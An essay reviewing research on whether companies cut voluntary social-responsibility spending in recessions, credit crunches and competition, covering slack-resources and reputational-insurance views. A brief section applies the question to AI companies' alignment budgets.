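# Corporate responsibility spending under financial and competitive pressure, and the durability of AI companies' alignment budgets

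## What voluntary responsibility spending is and how its rise and fall is measured

Voluntary responsibility spending, usually called corporate social responsibility (CSR), is money that companies spend on doing good when no law requires it. They give to schools and hospitals, run cleaner plants than their permits require, and pay for safety work beyond what inspectors check. Scholars argued for decades over whether companies should do this, and more recently they have studied why companies do it. A narrower question is whether companies stop when times are hard. Some researchers expect companies to cut this spending first when money is short, because nobody can force them to keep it. Others expect companies to protect it, because customers, employees and regulators would notice its loss.

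Responsibility spending is company spending on social, environmental or safety goals beyond what law or contract requires. *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman, 2012) mentions a charitable example, the $160 million General Electric gave to community and employee programmes in 2007. Other examples would be a factory owner fitting filters that bring emissions well under the legal limit, or a chemical company inspecting its tanks every month when the rules require yearly inspections. If the state made those filters compulsory, the owner would pay the same amount for them, but it would no longer count as responsibility spending.

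*Economic Perspectives on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Kitzmueller and Shimshack, 2012), a survey of the field, defines CSR as social or environmental conduct that goes beyond legal requirements, whatever the motive. The economist David Baron had wanted the definition to include motive too. The broader definition suits a study of durability because it doesn't prejudge how motive affects spending. A company may fund a clinic out of kindness, for publicity, or to please its chief executive, and the reason may determine how long the clinic stays open.

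### Recession, scarce finance and competition

"Hard times" can mean weak company finances, an unhealthy economy, or pressure from rivals, and writers on the subject often conflate them. *Corporate Social Performance and Economic Cycles* (Harrison and Berman, 2016) quotes a proposition by the sociologist John Campbell that companies behave less responsibly when their own finances are weak and the economy is unhealthy, two conditions that need not coincide.

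A recession affects nearly every company at once. Sales fall, and managers who still have money may hold on to it because they cannot tell how long the slump will last. Harrison and Berman point out that this uncertainty can change managers' attitudes even if their own company's profits have not fallen. They also give a reason why responsibility spending might rise instead, because a slump may be a good time for a company to set itself apart from its competitors. Spending is procyclical if it rises in good economic times and falls in bad ones, and countercyclical if it does the reverse.

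A single company can run short of finance even during a boom. Financial slack is the money a company has left after funding its most profitable projects. A company is financially constrained when it cannot raise enough money, at a cost it can bear, to fund everything it would like to do. Hong and colleagues give Google as an example of an unconstrained company. It has billions in cash and no need to sell shares, so its share price does not limit what it can spend on good works. For a constrained company, a low share price closes off a source of funds.

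Researchers can't observe financial constraint directly, so Hong and colleagues used three proxies: an index that combines cash flow, dividends, cash, debt and market value; whether the company buys back its own shares; and its bond rating. They concede that no measure is perfect. The index is a particular problem here because it includes market value, which may rise if investors who like responsible companies bid up their shares.

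Competition can tighten while the economy is growing and every company in the industry has cash. It can also both encourage and discourage responsibility spending. *The Market for CSR* (2014) points out that a monopolist has profits to spend on good works but little reason to do so, since customers will buy anyway, while a company in a crowded market has thin profits but may need a good reputation to attract buyers. Campbell expected the relationship between competition and responsibility to be curved rather than linear.

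In 2008 and 2009 many companies faced a slump and a credit shortage at the same time, so a cut in responsibility spending from those years is hard to interpret. Harrison and Berman reason that a weak economy reduces companies' slack, which in turn affects responsible conduct. They therefore compare conduct with economic growth while holding constant each company's cash, debt and profitability. The resulting estimate covers only the part of the economy's effect that does not come through the company's own finances. It therefore leaves out part of a recession's total effect, because weaker company finances are one of the main results of a recession.

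### What researchers can observe

Company accounts do not show responsibility spending as a separate item. Flammer and Ioannou (2021), in *Strategic management during the financial crisis*, explain that companies include it in broad categories such as selling, general and administrative expenses. Researchers have to use substitutes, mainly donation records, ratings, and outcomes such as injuries and emissions.

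Donation records measure money directly, but they miss much of it. An American company can deduct a gift as either a charitable donation or a business expense. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Corporate giving at lowest levels since 1970s philanthropy expert says* (2012) reports that gifts deducted as business expenses do not appear in the tax data behind a widely watched national estimate. Timing also affects the totals. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Corporate Giving's Growth Slows* (1999) reports that Pfizer paid $300 million into its own foundation in 1998. The newspaper's survey includes that money only when the foundation gives it away, and the foundation gave away $3.1 million that year. Low-cost loans to charities and a senior executive's free services do not appear in the charity budget at all.

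A change in tax law can by itself raise or lower recorded donations. From 2026, American companies can deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 1 percent of their taxable income. Stobbe (2026) reports in *Corporate social investments are shifting* that some companies are considering replacing grants with sponsorships and other business expenses. If they do, recorded donations will fall even where the recipients get as much as before.

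Whether corporate giving appears to be growing, shrinking or holding steady also depends on which summary figure is used. CECP (2026), the business group whose research Stobbe directs, followed a matched set of large companies and found that the median company's community investment rose 7.5 percent in 2025. Yet 52 percent of the companies cut theirs, and the total was flat.

Most academic studies rely on ratings instead, especially the KLD ratings, named after the research firm Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini. These yearly scores go back to 1991 and count each of a company's social and environmental strengths and concerns as one point. In Hong and colleagues' example, a company that does well on "charitable giving" and "innovative giving" but has a tax dispute gets two strengths and one concern in the community category. Many researchers then subtract concerns from strengths, which would give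 this company a net score of one.

A score of that kind does not measure the amount spent, so a company may halve a large donation programme without losing its point, or double a small one without gaining any. The scores also change slowly. Across the large companies in Hong and colleagues' sample, the net score had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) of 2.42 points, while its year-to-year change had a standard deviation of only 1.12. A study of a two-year slump therefore has to detect small changes on a coarse scale, and a finding of "no change" may mean that companies kept spending or that they made cuts that did not affect their scores.

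Subtracting concerns from strengths also causes problems. Flammer and Ioannou count only strengths in their main analysis because, they argue, strengths and concerns do not combine into a valid measure. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007) observe that a company with five strengths and five concerns surely differs from a company with one of each, though both have a net score of zero. A net score would also hide differences in how the two counts respond to the economy, which Harrison and Berman found can occur.

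Chatterji and colleagues checked KLD's environmental ratings against government records for 588 American companies between 1991 and 2003. Concerns summarized past pollution fairly well and somewhat predicted future pollution. One additional concern was associated with 33 percent higher emissions two years later, even after adjustment for the company's earlier emissions. Strengths, the part of the rating meant to capture voluntary effort, predicted almost nothing. KLD flagged only 53 percent of the 32 companies with the highest emissions for their size as having substantial emissions, compared with 81 percent of the largest polluters in absolute terms.

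Changes in the database add more noise. *MSCI (Formerly KLD)*, a data guide from the Madrid university UC3M, records that coverage grew to the 3,000 largest American companies in 2003, so an average over the whole database could shift that year without any company changing its behaviour. Harrison and Berman stopped their data at 2009 because KLD's owners added and dropped so many items in 2010 that later scores were no longer comparable with earlier ones. The ratings may also change how companies behave. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, in which companies that received good ratings later reduced their social performance.

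Outcomes such as injuries, toxic emissions and fines are closer to what people care about, but they can change for reasons unrelated to the budget. A factory running half its usual shifts emits less and has fewer injuries, even if its owner has just dismissed the safety staff. The harm from a cut may also take years to appear, and the data are published late. Chatterji and colleagues note that the American government published its toxic emissions data two years after the emissions occurred. Serious failures are too rare to show changes from year to year. In 98 percent of the yearly company records in that study, regulators had neither refused a hazardous-waste permit nor shut down an offshore platform.

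### Dollars and shares

Even with a perfect record of spending, an analyst would have to choose between measuring it in dollars and measuring it as a share of some larger total. One measure can rise while the other falls, as these invented figures for one company show.

| | Total spending | Responsibility budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| Year 2 (boom) | $300 million | $15 million | 5% |
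| Year 3 (slump) | $120 million | $12 million | 10% |

In the boom, the company raises the budget by 50%, but the budget's share halves. In the slump, the company cuts the budget by 20%, and the share doubles. The spending is therefore procyclical in dollars but countercyclical as a share.

Giving can rise as a percentage of profits simply because profits fall. When profits at Bankers Trust, an American bank, fell from $1.2 billion to $163 million in 1998, its giving stayed the same, but the Chronicle of Philanthropy's survey put that giving at 8.6 percent of profits, up from little more than 1 percent. The choice of measure also matters in Stobbe's account of the past two decades, in which corporate giving rose and fell with pre-tax profits but stayed flat as a percentage of revenue.

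A long-term fall in the share of profits that companies give to charity may partly reflect how they record their giving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Share of company profits given to charity drops* describes a fall from 2.4 percent of pre-tax earnings in 1986 to 1.1 percent in 1997, and one explanation it gives is that companies may report some philanthropy as a business expense. Dollar figures also need adjusting for inflation. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates American corporate giving at $43.67 billion, up 3.1 percent on the year before but only 0.5 percent after inflation, which it treats as flat. The researchers usually finalise these estimates two or three years later.

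Whether to measure spending in dollars or relative to the company's size depends on the problem. For donations to a food bank, the dollar amount matters more because it determines how many meals the food bank can buy. For pollution control, spending relative to size matters more. A company that triples its output has roughly three times as much pollution to clean up, so if its budget grew by only half, it would fall further behind.

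### Comparing two groups

If a company's score falls after a credit crisis, it might have fallen anyway. The standard way to account for this is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar group that was not.

Flammer and Ioannou illustrate their version with two imaginary companies that each took out a ten-year loan in mid-1997. Company A must renew its loan in July 2007 and company B in August 2007. Between those dates credit markets seized up, and one common gauge of the price of credit risk rose from about half a percentage point to two. Neither company could have foreseen this in 1997, so which one got the expensive loan is close to a matter of luck. They then compared 382 actual companies whose debt fell due in the six months before August 2007 with 288 whose debt fell due in the six months after.

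With invented scores, the arithmetic runs as follows. Between 2007 and 2009 the average number of strengths in the lucky group rises from 2.0 to 2.6, and in the unlucky group from 2.0 to 2.2. Someone who saw only the unlucky group would conclude that dear credit did no harm, since its score went up. But the lucky group shows how much the score would have risen without the shock, and the estimate is the gap between the two changes:

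(2.2 − 2.0) − (2.6 − 2.0) = −0.4

The method depends on the assumption that, without the shock, both groups would have changed by the same amount. This is easier to believe when the shock's timing is due to chance. Hong and colleagues had to do more to support the assumption. They used the share boom of the late 1990s, which made money easier to raise, and compared companies that had been short of finance in 1991 and 1992 with companies that had not been. They left out technology companies, in case the boom had changed their behaviour for other reasons.

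Flammer and Ioannou's design can isolate the effect of expensive credit, but not the effect of the recession itself on responsibility spending. Both of their groups went through the same recession, so any effect it had equally on both cancels out in the subtraction.

### Alignment budgets

An AI company's alignment budget is the money, staff and compute (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models) that it voluntarily devotes to making its models reliably do what people intend. This is a form of responsibility spending on safety, and as with other responsibility spending, the company could cut it in a slump, when investors hold back, or when a rival pulls ahead. The difference between the amount spent and its share of the total may matter even more here, because when a company's total compute is growing fast, alignment researchers can get more compute every year and still have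 a shrinking share of the total.

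## The view that companies do good only when they have money to spare

On the simplest account, responsibility spending is a luxury. A company first pays for whatever keeps the business running and growing, then spends what is left on good works. This spending would therefore rise in good years and fall in bad ones, however sincerely the managers care about the cause. Harrison and Berman quote a phrase that the management scholar R. E. Freeman recorded in 1984 as common among executives: social responsibility "is fine, if you can afford it".

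Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, presented this view as slack resources theory and tested it on 469 large American companies. They compared each company's profits in 1989 with its social responsibility ratings from KLD in 1990. They combined the ratings into an index using weights from three specialists, who gave employee relations the most weight and dealings with South Africa the least. Among companies of similar size, debt and industry, one whose return on assets was a standard deviation higher scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the index. Return on equity and return on sales gave weaker results in the same direction.

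The raw correlations were small, between 0.08 and 0.13, so differences in profit account for less than 2 percent of the differences in scores. Waddock and Graves also found that the 1990 ratings predicted profits in 1991. They explained this with a second theory, good management, which holds that a company that treats its staff, customers and neighbours well gets better work, more sales and fewer disputes. They suggested that profits and good works increase each other in a "virtuous circle". But profitable companies tend to stay profitable, so ratings that reflected only past profits would also predict later profits.

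Zhao and Murrell (2016), in *Revisiting the Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, repeated the study with more companies and more years, and concluded that its findings may not carry over to other samples. They stress that responsibility may not raise profits. The slack view requires only that profits increase responsibility, and that claim has had more support. *Slack-resources hypothesis*, a study of 624 American companies from 2001 to 2007, found that earlier financial success raised later social scores, though only in particular areas. Rusinova and Wernicke (2016), in *Access to Finance and Corporate Social Responsibility*, cite a 2007 review by Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, who concluded that past financial performance explains much of the link between profit and responsibility.

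### How a company divides scarce cash

Hong and colleagues turned the idea into a small model. A company has cash Γ to divide between capital K (machines, buildings and so on) and goodness G, their word for responsibility spending. It can't spend more than it has:

K + G ≤ Γ

Γ includes what the company can borrow or raise by selling shares, so a stock-market boom increases it and a credit shortage reduces it. (It could equally stand for some other scarce input, such as floor space or computing power.) Capital produces output αf(K), where α measures how productive the company is, and each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before. In the simplest version the company chooses K and G to maximise

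αf(K) − K − G + v(G)

where v(G) is the benefit it gets from goodness. That benefit also grows more slowly as G rises.

The first dollar of capital is enormously valuable, because a company with no capital produces nothing. Formally, its return is infinite. The first dollar of goodness brings only a limited benefit. From this difference Hong and colleagues derive three regions:

- With ample cash, the company buys capital until the last dollar of it returns exactly a dollar, and does the same with goodness. Cash beyond that point changes neither.
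- With less cash, it has to stop short on both. It divides the money so that the last dollar earns the same return in either use, and any extra cash raises K and G together.
- Below a cut-off, Γ*, even the first dollar of goodness is worth less than one more dollar of capital. Everything goes into capital and G is zero.

Suppose output is 20√K and the benefit of goodness is 30 ln(1 + G/20), where ln is the natural logarithm. The last dollar of capital then returns 10/√K, and the last dollar of goodness returns 30/(20 + G). Both equal 1 when K is 100 and G is 10, so the company needs 110 to do everything it would like. If it has only 80, it looks for the split that makes the two returns equal:

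10/√K = 30/(20 + G), with K + G = 80

The calculation gives about 74 for capital and 5.8 for goodness. The rest of this table is calculated the same way. Its last column shows output minus both kinds of spending, excluding any benefit from goodness.

| Cash Γ | Capital K | Goodness G | Return on the last dollar | Output − K − G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 90.0 |
| 80 | 74 | 5.8 | 1.16 | 92.2 |
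| 60 | 57 | 2.7 | 1.32 | 91.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 1.58 | 86.5 |

When cash falls from 110 to 80, the company cuts capital by about 26 and goodness by only 4, but that is 42 percent of its goodness and 26 percent of its capital. At 60, goodness is down 73 percent and capital 43 percent. The company stops spending on goodness once cash falls to about 44, because another dollar of capital then returns 1.5, the most that the first dollar of goodness can return. A company with 200 could lose 90 without cutting either.

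This reasoning holds whatever the company's motive. The benefit v(G) might be extra sales to admiring customers or the chief executive's pleasure in seeing the company's name on a hospital wing. Either way, the company compares the return on the last dollar spent on goodness with the return on the last dollar of capital, and when it needs capital more urgently, it spends less on goodness. Hong and colleagues also prove the result for a more general version, in which the company values profits and goodness in almost any combination, provided the two are not very close substitutes.

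The last column of the table shows why they distrust studies that find responsible companies more profitable. If the chief executive gets the whole benefit of goodness and the company gets none, the more generous companies among those with cash of 40, 60 and 80 still have higher profits, because the cash that lets them give more also lets them invest more. An analyst could easily conclude that giving raises profits, though in this example it earns the company nothing. The pattern doesn't hold among the richest companies, where the last few dollars of capital add little profit and the gifts start to reduce profits noticeably.

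The result that goodness falls proportionally more than capital depends on the assumption that the company can do without goodness altogether. If the benefit of goodness is instead 10 ln G, the first dollars of goodness are as indispensable as the first dollars of capital. With cash of 110, the company again chooses 100 of capital and 10 of goodness. With cash of 80, it now chooses about 71.5 and 8.5, so goodness falls by 15 percent and capital by 28 percent. The slack view therefore needs evidence that companies treat responsibility as more dispensable than capital.

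The model also covers only one period, so a company isn't penalized for giving half as much as it did the year before, and its good works this year can't help it raise money next year.

### Tests on large American companies

Hong and colleagues tested their predictions on large American companies in the S&P 500 index from 1991 to 2008. They first compared the net KLD scores of companies in the same industry and year. Companies with easier access to money had higher scores, whichever of their three stand-ins for financial constraint they used.

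| Measure of constraint | Comparison | Difference in net score | Share of the scores' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of company finances | One standard deviation less constrained | 0.16 | 7% |
| Share buybacks | Bought back shares the year before, against did not | 0.23 | 10% |
| Bond rating | One standard deviation better (about three notches) | 0.45 | 19% |

These differences are modest. Even the largest is under a fifth of the ordinary spread between companies, so other factors must mostly explain why some companies have better records than others. This kind of comparison also cannot establish cause, since bad management may lead to both a poor bond rating and poor relations with staff.

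To test whether money was the cause, they looked at the internet share bubble of the late 1990s. An earlier study by Campello and Graham had found that companies short of finance used the bubble to sell shares, invest and build up cash. If a lack of money had been holding back their good works, these companies should have caught up with the others during the bubble and fallen behind again afterwards.

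Constrained companies did gain on the others during the bubble. Those that had bought back no shares in 1991 and 1992 gained about 0.29 points on the rest. The gain was slightly larger than the usual gap between constrained and unconstrained companies on the buyback measure and the index, and about two-thirds of the gap on bond ratings. On the buyback measure, the two groups had similar scores before and after the bubble, so the constrained companies overtook the others instead of catching up. Hong and colleagues admit they cannot easily explain this.

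The constrained companies might have been improving for some unrelated reason. To check this, Hong and colleagues compared the bubble separately with the years before it and the years after it. If the companies had been improving steadily, they would have looked better in the bubble than before it but better still afterwards, so the two estimates would have had opposite signs. Instead the estimates were similar. On the index, for example, they were 0.15 and 0.17 respectively.

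The later comparison matters most for durability because it covers the period when money became scarce again. However, it has fewer observations, so its estimates are imprecise, and none of the three for the net score differs significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. The study is therefore fairly convincing that constrained companies do more good when money becomes easier to get, but less convincing that they cut back when it becomes scarce.

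The bubble years may also have differed in ways unrelated to finance. Jobs were plentiful, and companies competing for staff may have improved their benefits and family policies, which KLD counts as strengths. That would distort the comparison only if it affected constrained companies more than others, which is possible if they were hiring faster. But when Hong and colleagues examined the six rated areas separately, the estimates were positive in five, though less precise, so better treatment of staff can't be the whole explanation.

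Their second test used changes in individual share prices, which should matter mainly to companies that need to sell shares. When they sorted companies by the index, scores rose with the share price (relative to the book value of the company's assets) among constrained companies but not among the others. Sorting by bond rating gave a similar contrast, while sorting by buybacks gave a small difference that could be due to chance. The effect was again modest. Across all companies, a share price one standard deviation higher went with a score about a tenth of a point higher. A rising share price may also reflect good news about the business, which could encourage generosity for other reasons.

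Hong and colleagues then asked whether responsibility spending is more dispensable than other spending. They repeated the bubble comparison for capital spending and for research and development. Relative to other companies, those that had bought back no shares increased capital spending by about 3 percent of its average and research spending by nearly $50 million, or 14 percent of its average. Their responsibility scores rose by 12 percent of a standard deviation, compared with 8 percent for research and 4 percent for capital spending. They conclude that money matters much more for responsibility than for the other two, and that companies do not regard good works as part of their core business.

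The responses fall in the order the slack view predicts, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the six estimates for capital and research, only one differs from zero at the 5 percent level, so the true effects could be larger or smaller than they appear. Hong and colleagues do not formally test whether the responses differ from one another. They also compare sums of money with rating points, which do not measure spending.

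### The 2004 tax holiday

Rusinova and Wernicke also used a change in American tax law to test the effect of easier access to money. American companies had been leaving large profits in their foreign subsidiaries because profits brought home were taxed at 35 percent. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 temporarily cut the rate to 5.25 percent. The act made an unusually clean experiment because Congress had not passed it to encourage corporate responsibility.

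Rusinova and Wernicke followed 908 companies from 2001 to 2007 and searched thousands of their official filings, finding that 253 had used the holiday. Because companies chose whether to bring money home, the researchers also estimated how likely each one was to do so and adjusted for it. They ranked companies on a scale of financial constraint from 0 to 1, using a different index from those of Hong and colleagues.

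The least constrained companies raised their net KLD scores by 1.04 points, a large change given that unconstrained companies in the sample averaged −0.39. The increase was smaller for more constrained companies, and the most constrained companies' scores fell by about 0.4 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. When Rusinova and Wernicke looked only at strengths, the most constrained companies' scores fell by about 0.8 points, which was statistically significant. Concerns barely changed.

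These estimates support the slack view in that cheaper cash led to more good works overall, with a company halfway along the scale gaining about 0.3 points. But they contradict the Hong model, in which constrained companies should respond most and unconstrained companies, which already spend as much as they want to, should not respond at all. The model also predicts that no company will cut goodness because it has more cash.

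Rusinova and Wernicke explain the fall through signalling. Lenders and investors can't easily tell whether a company is sound, so a company that needs their money may use good works to show that it is on good terms with its staff and customers and carries little risk. Once the tax holiday brought in cash from abroad, such a company had less need to reassure them. If they are right, a shortage of money makes good works harder to pay for but also gives a company more reason to be seen doing them.

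The result calls for some caution because the fall appears at the far end of the constraint scale, where a straight-line estimate can be misleading. Companies with large profits held abroad are also an odd group for studying severe shortages of money. Rusinova and Wernicke observe a change in scores that signalling could explain, but not the signalling itself.

### Corporate giving through booms and slumps

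If companies give from what is left over, total corporate giving should follow the business cycle. Branca, Pina and Catalão-Lopes (2012), in *Corporate Giving, Competition and the Economic Cycle*, found that it does. Using American tax records from 1990 to 2008, they found a correlation of 0.67 between corporate giving and GDP after removing long-run trends.

Their own explanation, however, does not involve spare money. In their model a company gives in order to attract customers, much as it advertises. For a company without close rivals, the most profitable amount of giving S, as a share of revenue R, is

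S/R = η/ε

where η is the percentage by which sales rise when giving rises by 1 percent, and ε is the percentage by which they fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If η is 0.002 and ε is 2, the company should give away 0.1 percent of its revenue. With revenue of $10 billion it gives $10 million, and if a recession cuts revenue to $9 billion, it gives $9 million. The company may have a full treasury throughout. It gives less because its gifts now have fewer sales to boost. Procyclical giving is therefore what one would expect if companies give only what they can spare, but also if they give purely for profit.

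Branca and colleagues also found that past revenue and past GDP helped to predict giving, but past profits did not. This fits poorly with the slack view, since profits should be a better guide to spare money than sales are. However, they had only 19 yearly figures, so they could easily have missed a real effect of profits.

Branca and colleagues reproduce figures on the financial crisis from a survey of about 150 companies by the business group CECP.

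| Median company | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving, $ million | 21.9 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 19.3 |
| Giving as a share of revenue | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Giving as a share of pre-tax profit | 0.88% | 0.92% | 1.23% | 1.12% |

Median giving kept rising in 2008, when the economy was already in recession, then fell 26 percent in 2009. Companies often set their giving budgets in advance, which might explain the delay. As a share of profit, giving was higher in 2009 than in 2007, even though median giving had fallen 18 percent in dollars.

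Giving also fell as a share of revenue in 2009, from 0.13 to 0.10 percent. A company that gave a fixed fraction of its sales would have cut less, so the drop suggests that some companies treated giving as more dispensable than their other costs. The pattern may not have been general, since Branca and colleagues note that the share changed little in most industries over the four years as a whole.

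Corporate giving has grown since the next recession, in 2020. Giving USA reports a 60 percent rise in the five years to 2025, which implies a total of about $27 billion in 2020. Fortune (2026) puts the rise at almost 30 percent after inflation. Some of the increase may be recovery, since the period starts in a recession year.

Giving appears to have kept pace with profits over part of this period. Corporate giving set a record in 2024, even after inflation, and the Giving USA announcement carried by DCN News credited strong GDP and pre-tax profits. Purpose Possible's *What We Learned from the 2025 Giving USA Report* (2025) puts corporate giving that year at a steady 1.1 percent of pre-tax profits. If companies give a constant share, the dollar amount rises and falls with profits.

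These recent figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Until Giving USA's estimates are final, they are based partly on statistical models that use economic indicators, so they may follow the economy only because economic data went into them. The tax records that Branca and colleagues used do not have this problem.

Corporate giving programmes can evidently shrink for reasons other than a lack of money. Giving USA describes most economic indicators in 2025 as favourable to giving, yet corporate giving was flat after inflation. NonProfit PRO's *Giving USA 2026* (2026) cites surveys in which many companies were narrowing or reshaping their philanthropy because of political and regulatory scrutiny. Budgets may be tightening as well. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Outlook for Corporate Citizenship and Philanthropy* (2026), 17 percent of the managers surveyed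 expected to put fewer resources into sponsorships, probably because of tighter budgets, economic uncertainty and pressure to show that the spending serves the business.

### Strengths and concerns in a weak economy

Donations are only one part of corporate responsibility. Harrison and Berman looked at a wider range of it, comparing KLD ratings of 837 companies from 1995 to 2009 with growth in GDP per person in the previous year. They kept strengths and concerns separate.

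After a year of slow growth, concerns increased. Companies had more trouble over employee relations, product safety, pollution and dealings with their communities, as one would expect if managers were saving money on prevention and compliance. But some of the increase is close to automatic, because KLD counts large layoffs as a concern, and companies lay people off in recessions whatever they think about social responsibility.

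Strengths also increased, which surprised Harrison and Berman. When growth was one percentage point slower, their combined measure of strengths rose by about 1.0 (more than a third of its standard deviation) and their measure of concerns rose by about 0.3 (a seventh of its standard deviation). Most of the additional strengths were in diversity and the environment. Community strengths, which include charitable giving, did not change.

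They suggest reasons besides standing out from competitors. Many diversity measures cost little, such as appointing a woman to the board or buying from minority-owned suppliers, and some environmental projects save money. A recession also makes responsibility programmes more attractive relative to ordinary investment, because few companies want to build a factory when they don't know who will buy its products.

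Hong's model can produce the same effect. The company with cash of 80 spent 5.8 on goodness. If a slump lowers its output from 20√K to 16√K but leaves its cash unchanged, it wants only 64 of capital. That leaves 16, more than enough for the 10 of goodness it always wanted, so its responsibility spending rises by more than two-thirds. Harrison and Berman's method is suited to detecting this effect because it holds cash constant. In a real slump the company would probably lose cash as well, and the outcome would depend on whether its cash or its desired investment fell further.

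Their control variables give the slack view mixed support. Companies that held more of their assets in cash had more strengths, as the view predicts, but more profitable companies had slightly fewer. Together with the tax records, in which profits did not predict giving, this suggests that reported profit may be a poor measure of the money managers feel free to spend.

Much of Harrison and Berman's result could simply reflect trends over time. Hong and colleagues show that average strengths and average concerns both rose between 1991 and 2008, while American growth was faster in the late 1990s than in most of the following decade. Both counts would therefore tend to be higher in the slow-growth years even if no company reacted to the economy, and Harrison and Berman's list of explanatory variables includes no time trend. They had thousands of company records but only 15 yearly figures for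 national growth. Their finding on concerns at least fits what is known about cost-cutting. The finding on strengths is more doubtful, although Flammer and Ioannou, who studied the credit crunch of 2007, also found that companies facing expensive credit kept up their responsibility programmes.

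## The view that companies protect responsibility spending because it pays

If responsibility spending earns a return, a company has no more reason to cut it in a slump than any other good investment. *Corporate Responsibility and the Recession* (Barnor, 2009) quotes a 2008 lecture in which Stuart Rose, executive chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, argued for keeping such commitments because "our customers have long memories".

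On the strategic view, responsibility spending pays because it builds trust. Staff, customers and lenders cannot check most of what a company promises them. An employee doesn't know whether the company will treat people decently if it has to make cuts, and a lender doesn't know whether managers are hiding bad news. They have to judge from past conduct, and a good record takes years to build. The record may make little difference in good times, when people are inclined to trust most companies anyway. It matters most in a crisis, after other companies have broken their promises. A company that drops its programmes to save money risks losing this trust when it most needs it, with no time to rebuild it.

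Bhattacharya, Good and Sardashti (2020), in *Doing good when times are bad*, apply this reasoning to customers. Shoppers can't easily tell how well a company makes its products, but they may notice that it gives to charity. They may then conclude that it cares about people, including customers, and doesn't need to save money on quality or safety. Such a signal works best if it is visible and costly to imitate, and weaker rivals will find it harder to afford in a recession. Among well-known American companies, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that good works during recessions were associated with higher brand value, because customers thought better of the brand's quality. But they didn't account for the cost of particular programmes, so the gain may not have covered the expense.

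Lenders may respond similarly. Amiraslani, Lins and colleagues found in *Trust, Social Capital, and the Bond Market Benefits of ESG Performance* that companies with strong social and environmental records could borrow more during the 2008–09 crisis, at lower interest and for longer. The benefit was greater where lenders had more reason to fear that managers would act against lenders' interests. This matters for the slack view because it means responsibility spending can bring in money as well as use it up.

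### Reputational insurance

A manufacturer can use futures markets to protect itself against rising raw material prices, but Minor and Morgan point out in *CSR as Reputation Insurance* that there is no obvious market for insuring a reputation. They argue that companies partly insure themselves through good works. Reputational insurance is goodwill built in advance that softens the damage when something goes wrong.

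Suppose a chemical company has supported the local schools for ten years, and then one of its tanks leaks. Residents who believe it gave out of concern for the town credit it with good intentions. The management scholar Paul Godfrey called this credit moral capital. It makes residents more likely to see the leak as an accident than as the result of greed, so they punish the company less. Fewer customers leave, fewer employees resign, and officials may settle for a smaller penalty, so the share price falls less than it otherwise would. If residents think the company gave only to win them over, it gets no moral capital and none of these benefits.

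A hypothetical company has a 10 percent chance each year of a serious scandal, which would cost shareholders $500 million without goodwill and $300 million with it. The goodwill saves $200 million one year in ten, so as insurance it is worth up to $20 million a year. If cost-cutting in a recession raises the chance of a scandal to 15 percent, that value rises to as much as $30 million, so the recession strengthens the case for the programme while making it harder to fund.

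Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, tested the idea on 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They used an event study, which estimates the effect of news by comparing how a share price moved with how it would otherwise have been expected to move. Good works for society at large, or for groups with no direct business with the company, gave the share price some protection, but good works for trading partners did not. This may be because a company has an obvious commercial interest in treating its trading partners well, so it earns little moral credit for doing so.

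Shiu and Yang (2016), in *Does Engagement in Corporate Social Responsibility Provide Strategic Insurance-Like Effects?*, looked at a larger number of events and asked whether the length of a company's record mattered. They searched the Wall Street Journal for reports of fines, fraud, pollution and similar trouble at 399 large American companies, and kept 1,384 events that other news did not obscure. They then measured the long-term record R of each company from its KLD scores S in the three years before:

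R = ½S₁ + ¼S₂ + ⅛S₃

where S₁ is last year's score relative to the industry average, S₂ the score from the year before that, and so on. A company that scores 100 every year has a record of 87.5. If it scored zero for a single year, its record the year after would be 37.5, less than half as good. The weights are an assumption, although Shiu and Yang got similar results with two other sets.

Shiu and Yang found that a company's long-term responsibility record softened the fall in its share price after bad news, while the current year's score had no reliable effect. The protection was stronger for banks and makers of consumer goods than for companies that sell to other businesses. It disappeared after a second piece of bad news, a pattern they call a "credibility cliff".

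These results give a company with a long record a reason to keep it up, but they give other companies little reason to start one during a crisis. A company that has already had its first scandal also has less to protect. The evidence is not especially strong. For the full sample, the effect of the long-term record on the first day's share price barely meets the loosest conventional standard of significance, and the statistical models explain less than 4 percent of the variation in share price responses.

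### What companies cut when credit became expensive

Managers may cut responsibility spending even if it works as insurance. The best evidence on what they do comes from Flammer and Ioannou, who compared companies that had to renew their debt just after credit became expensive in August 2007 with companies that had renewed theirs just before. The two groups had been similar in size, profitability, debt and cash in 2006. Companies in the first group had to refinance $512 million on average, and their cost of debt rose from 5.8 to 9.8 percent. The extra interest came to about $20 million a year, or 6 percent of their profits.

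The table gives the difference between the two groups' changes from 2007 to 2009. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if expensive credit had no effect.

| | Effect of expensive credit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | −2.3% | 0.014 |
| Capital spending | −2.1% of the value of property, plant and equipment | 0.042 |
| Research and development | +0.1% of assets | 0.677 |
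| KLD strengths | −0.013 points | 0.838 |

Capital spending had averaged about 24 percent of the value of property, plant and equipment, and the unlucky companies cut that spending by roughly 9 percent relative to the lucky ones. They kept their research spending and responsibility scores almost exactly level with the lucky group's. The slack view predicts the opposite order, with responsibility cut first.

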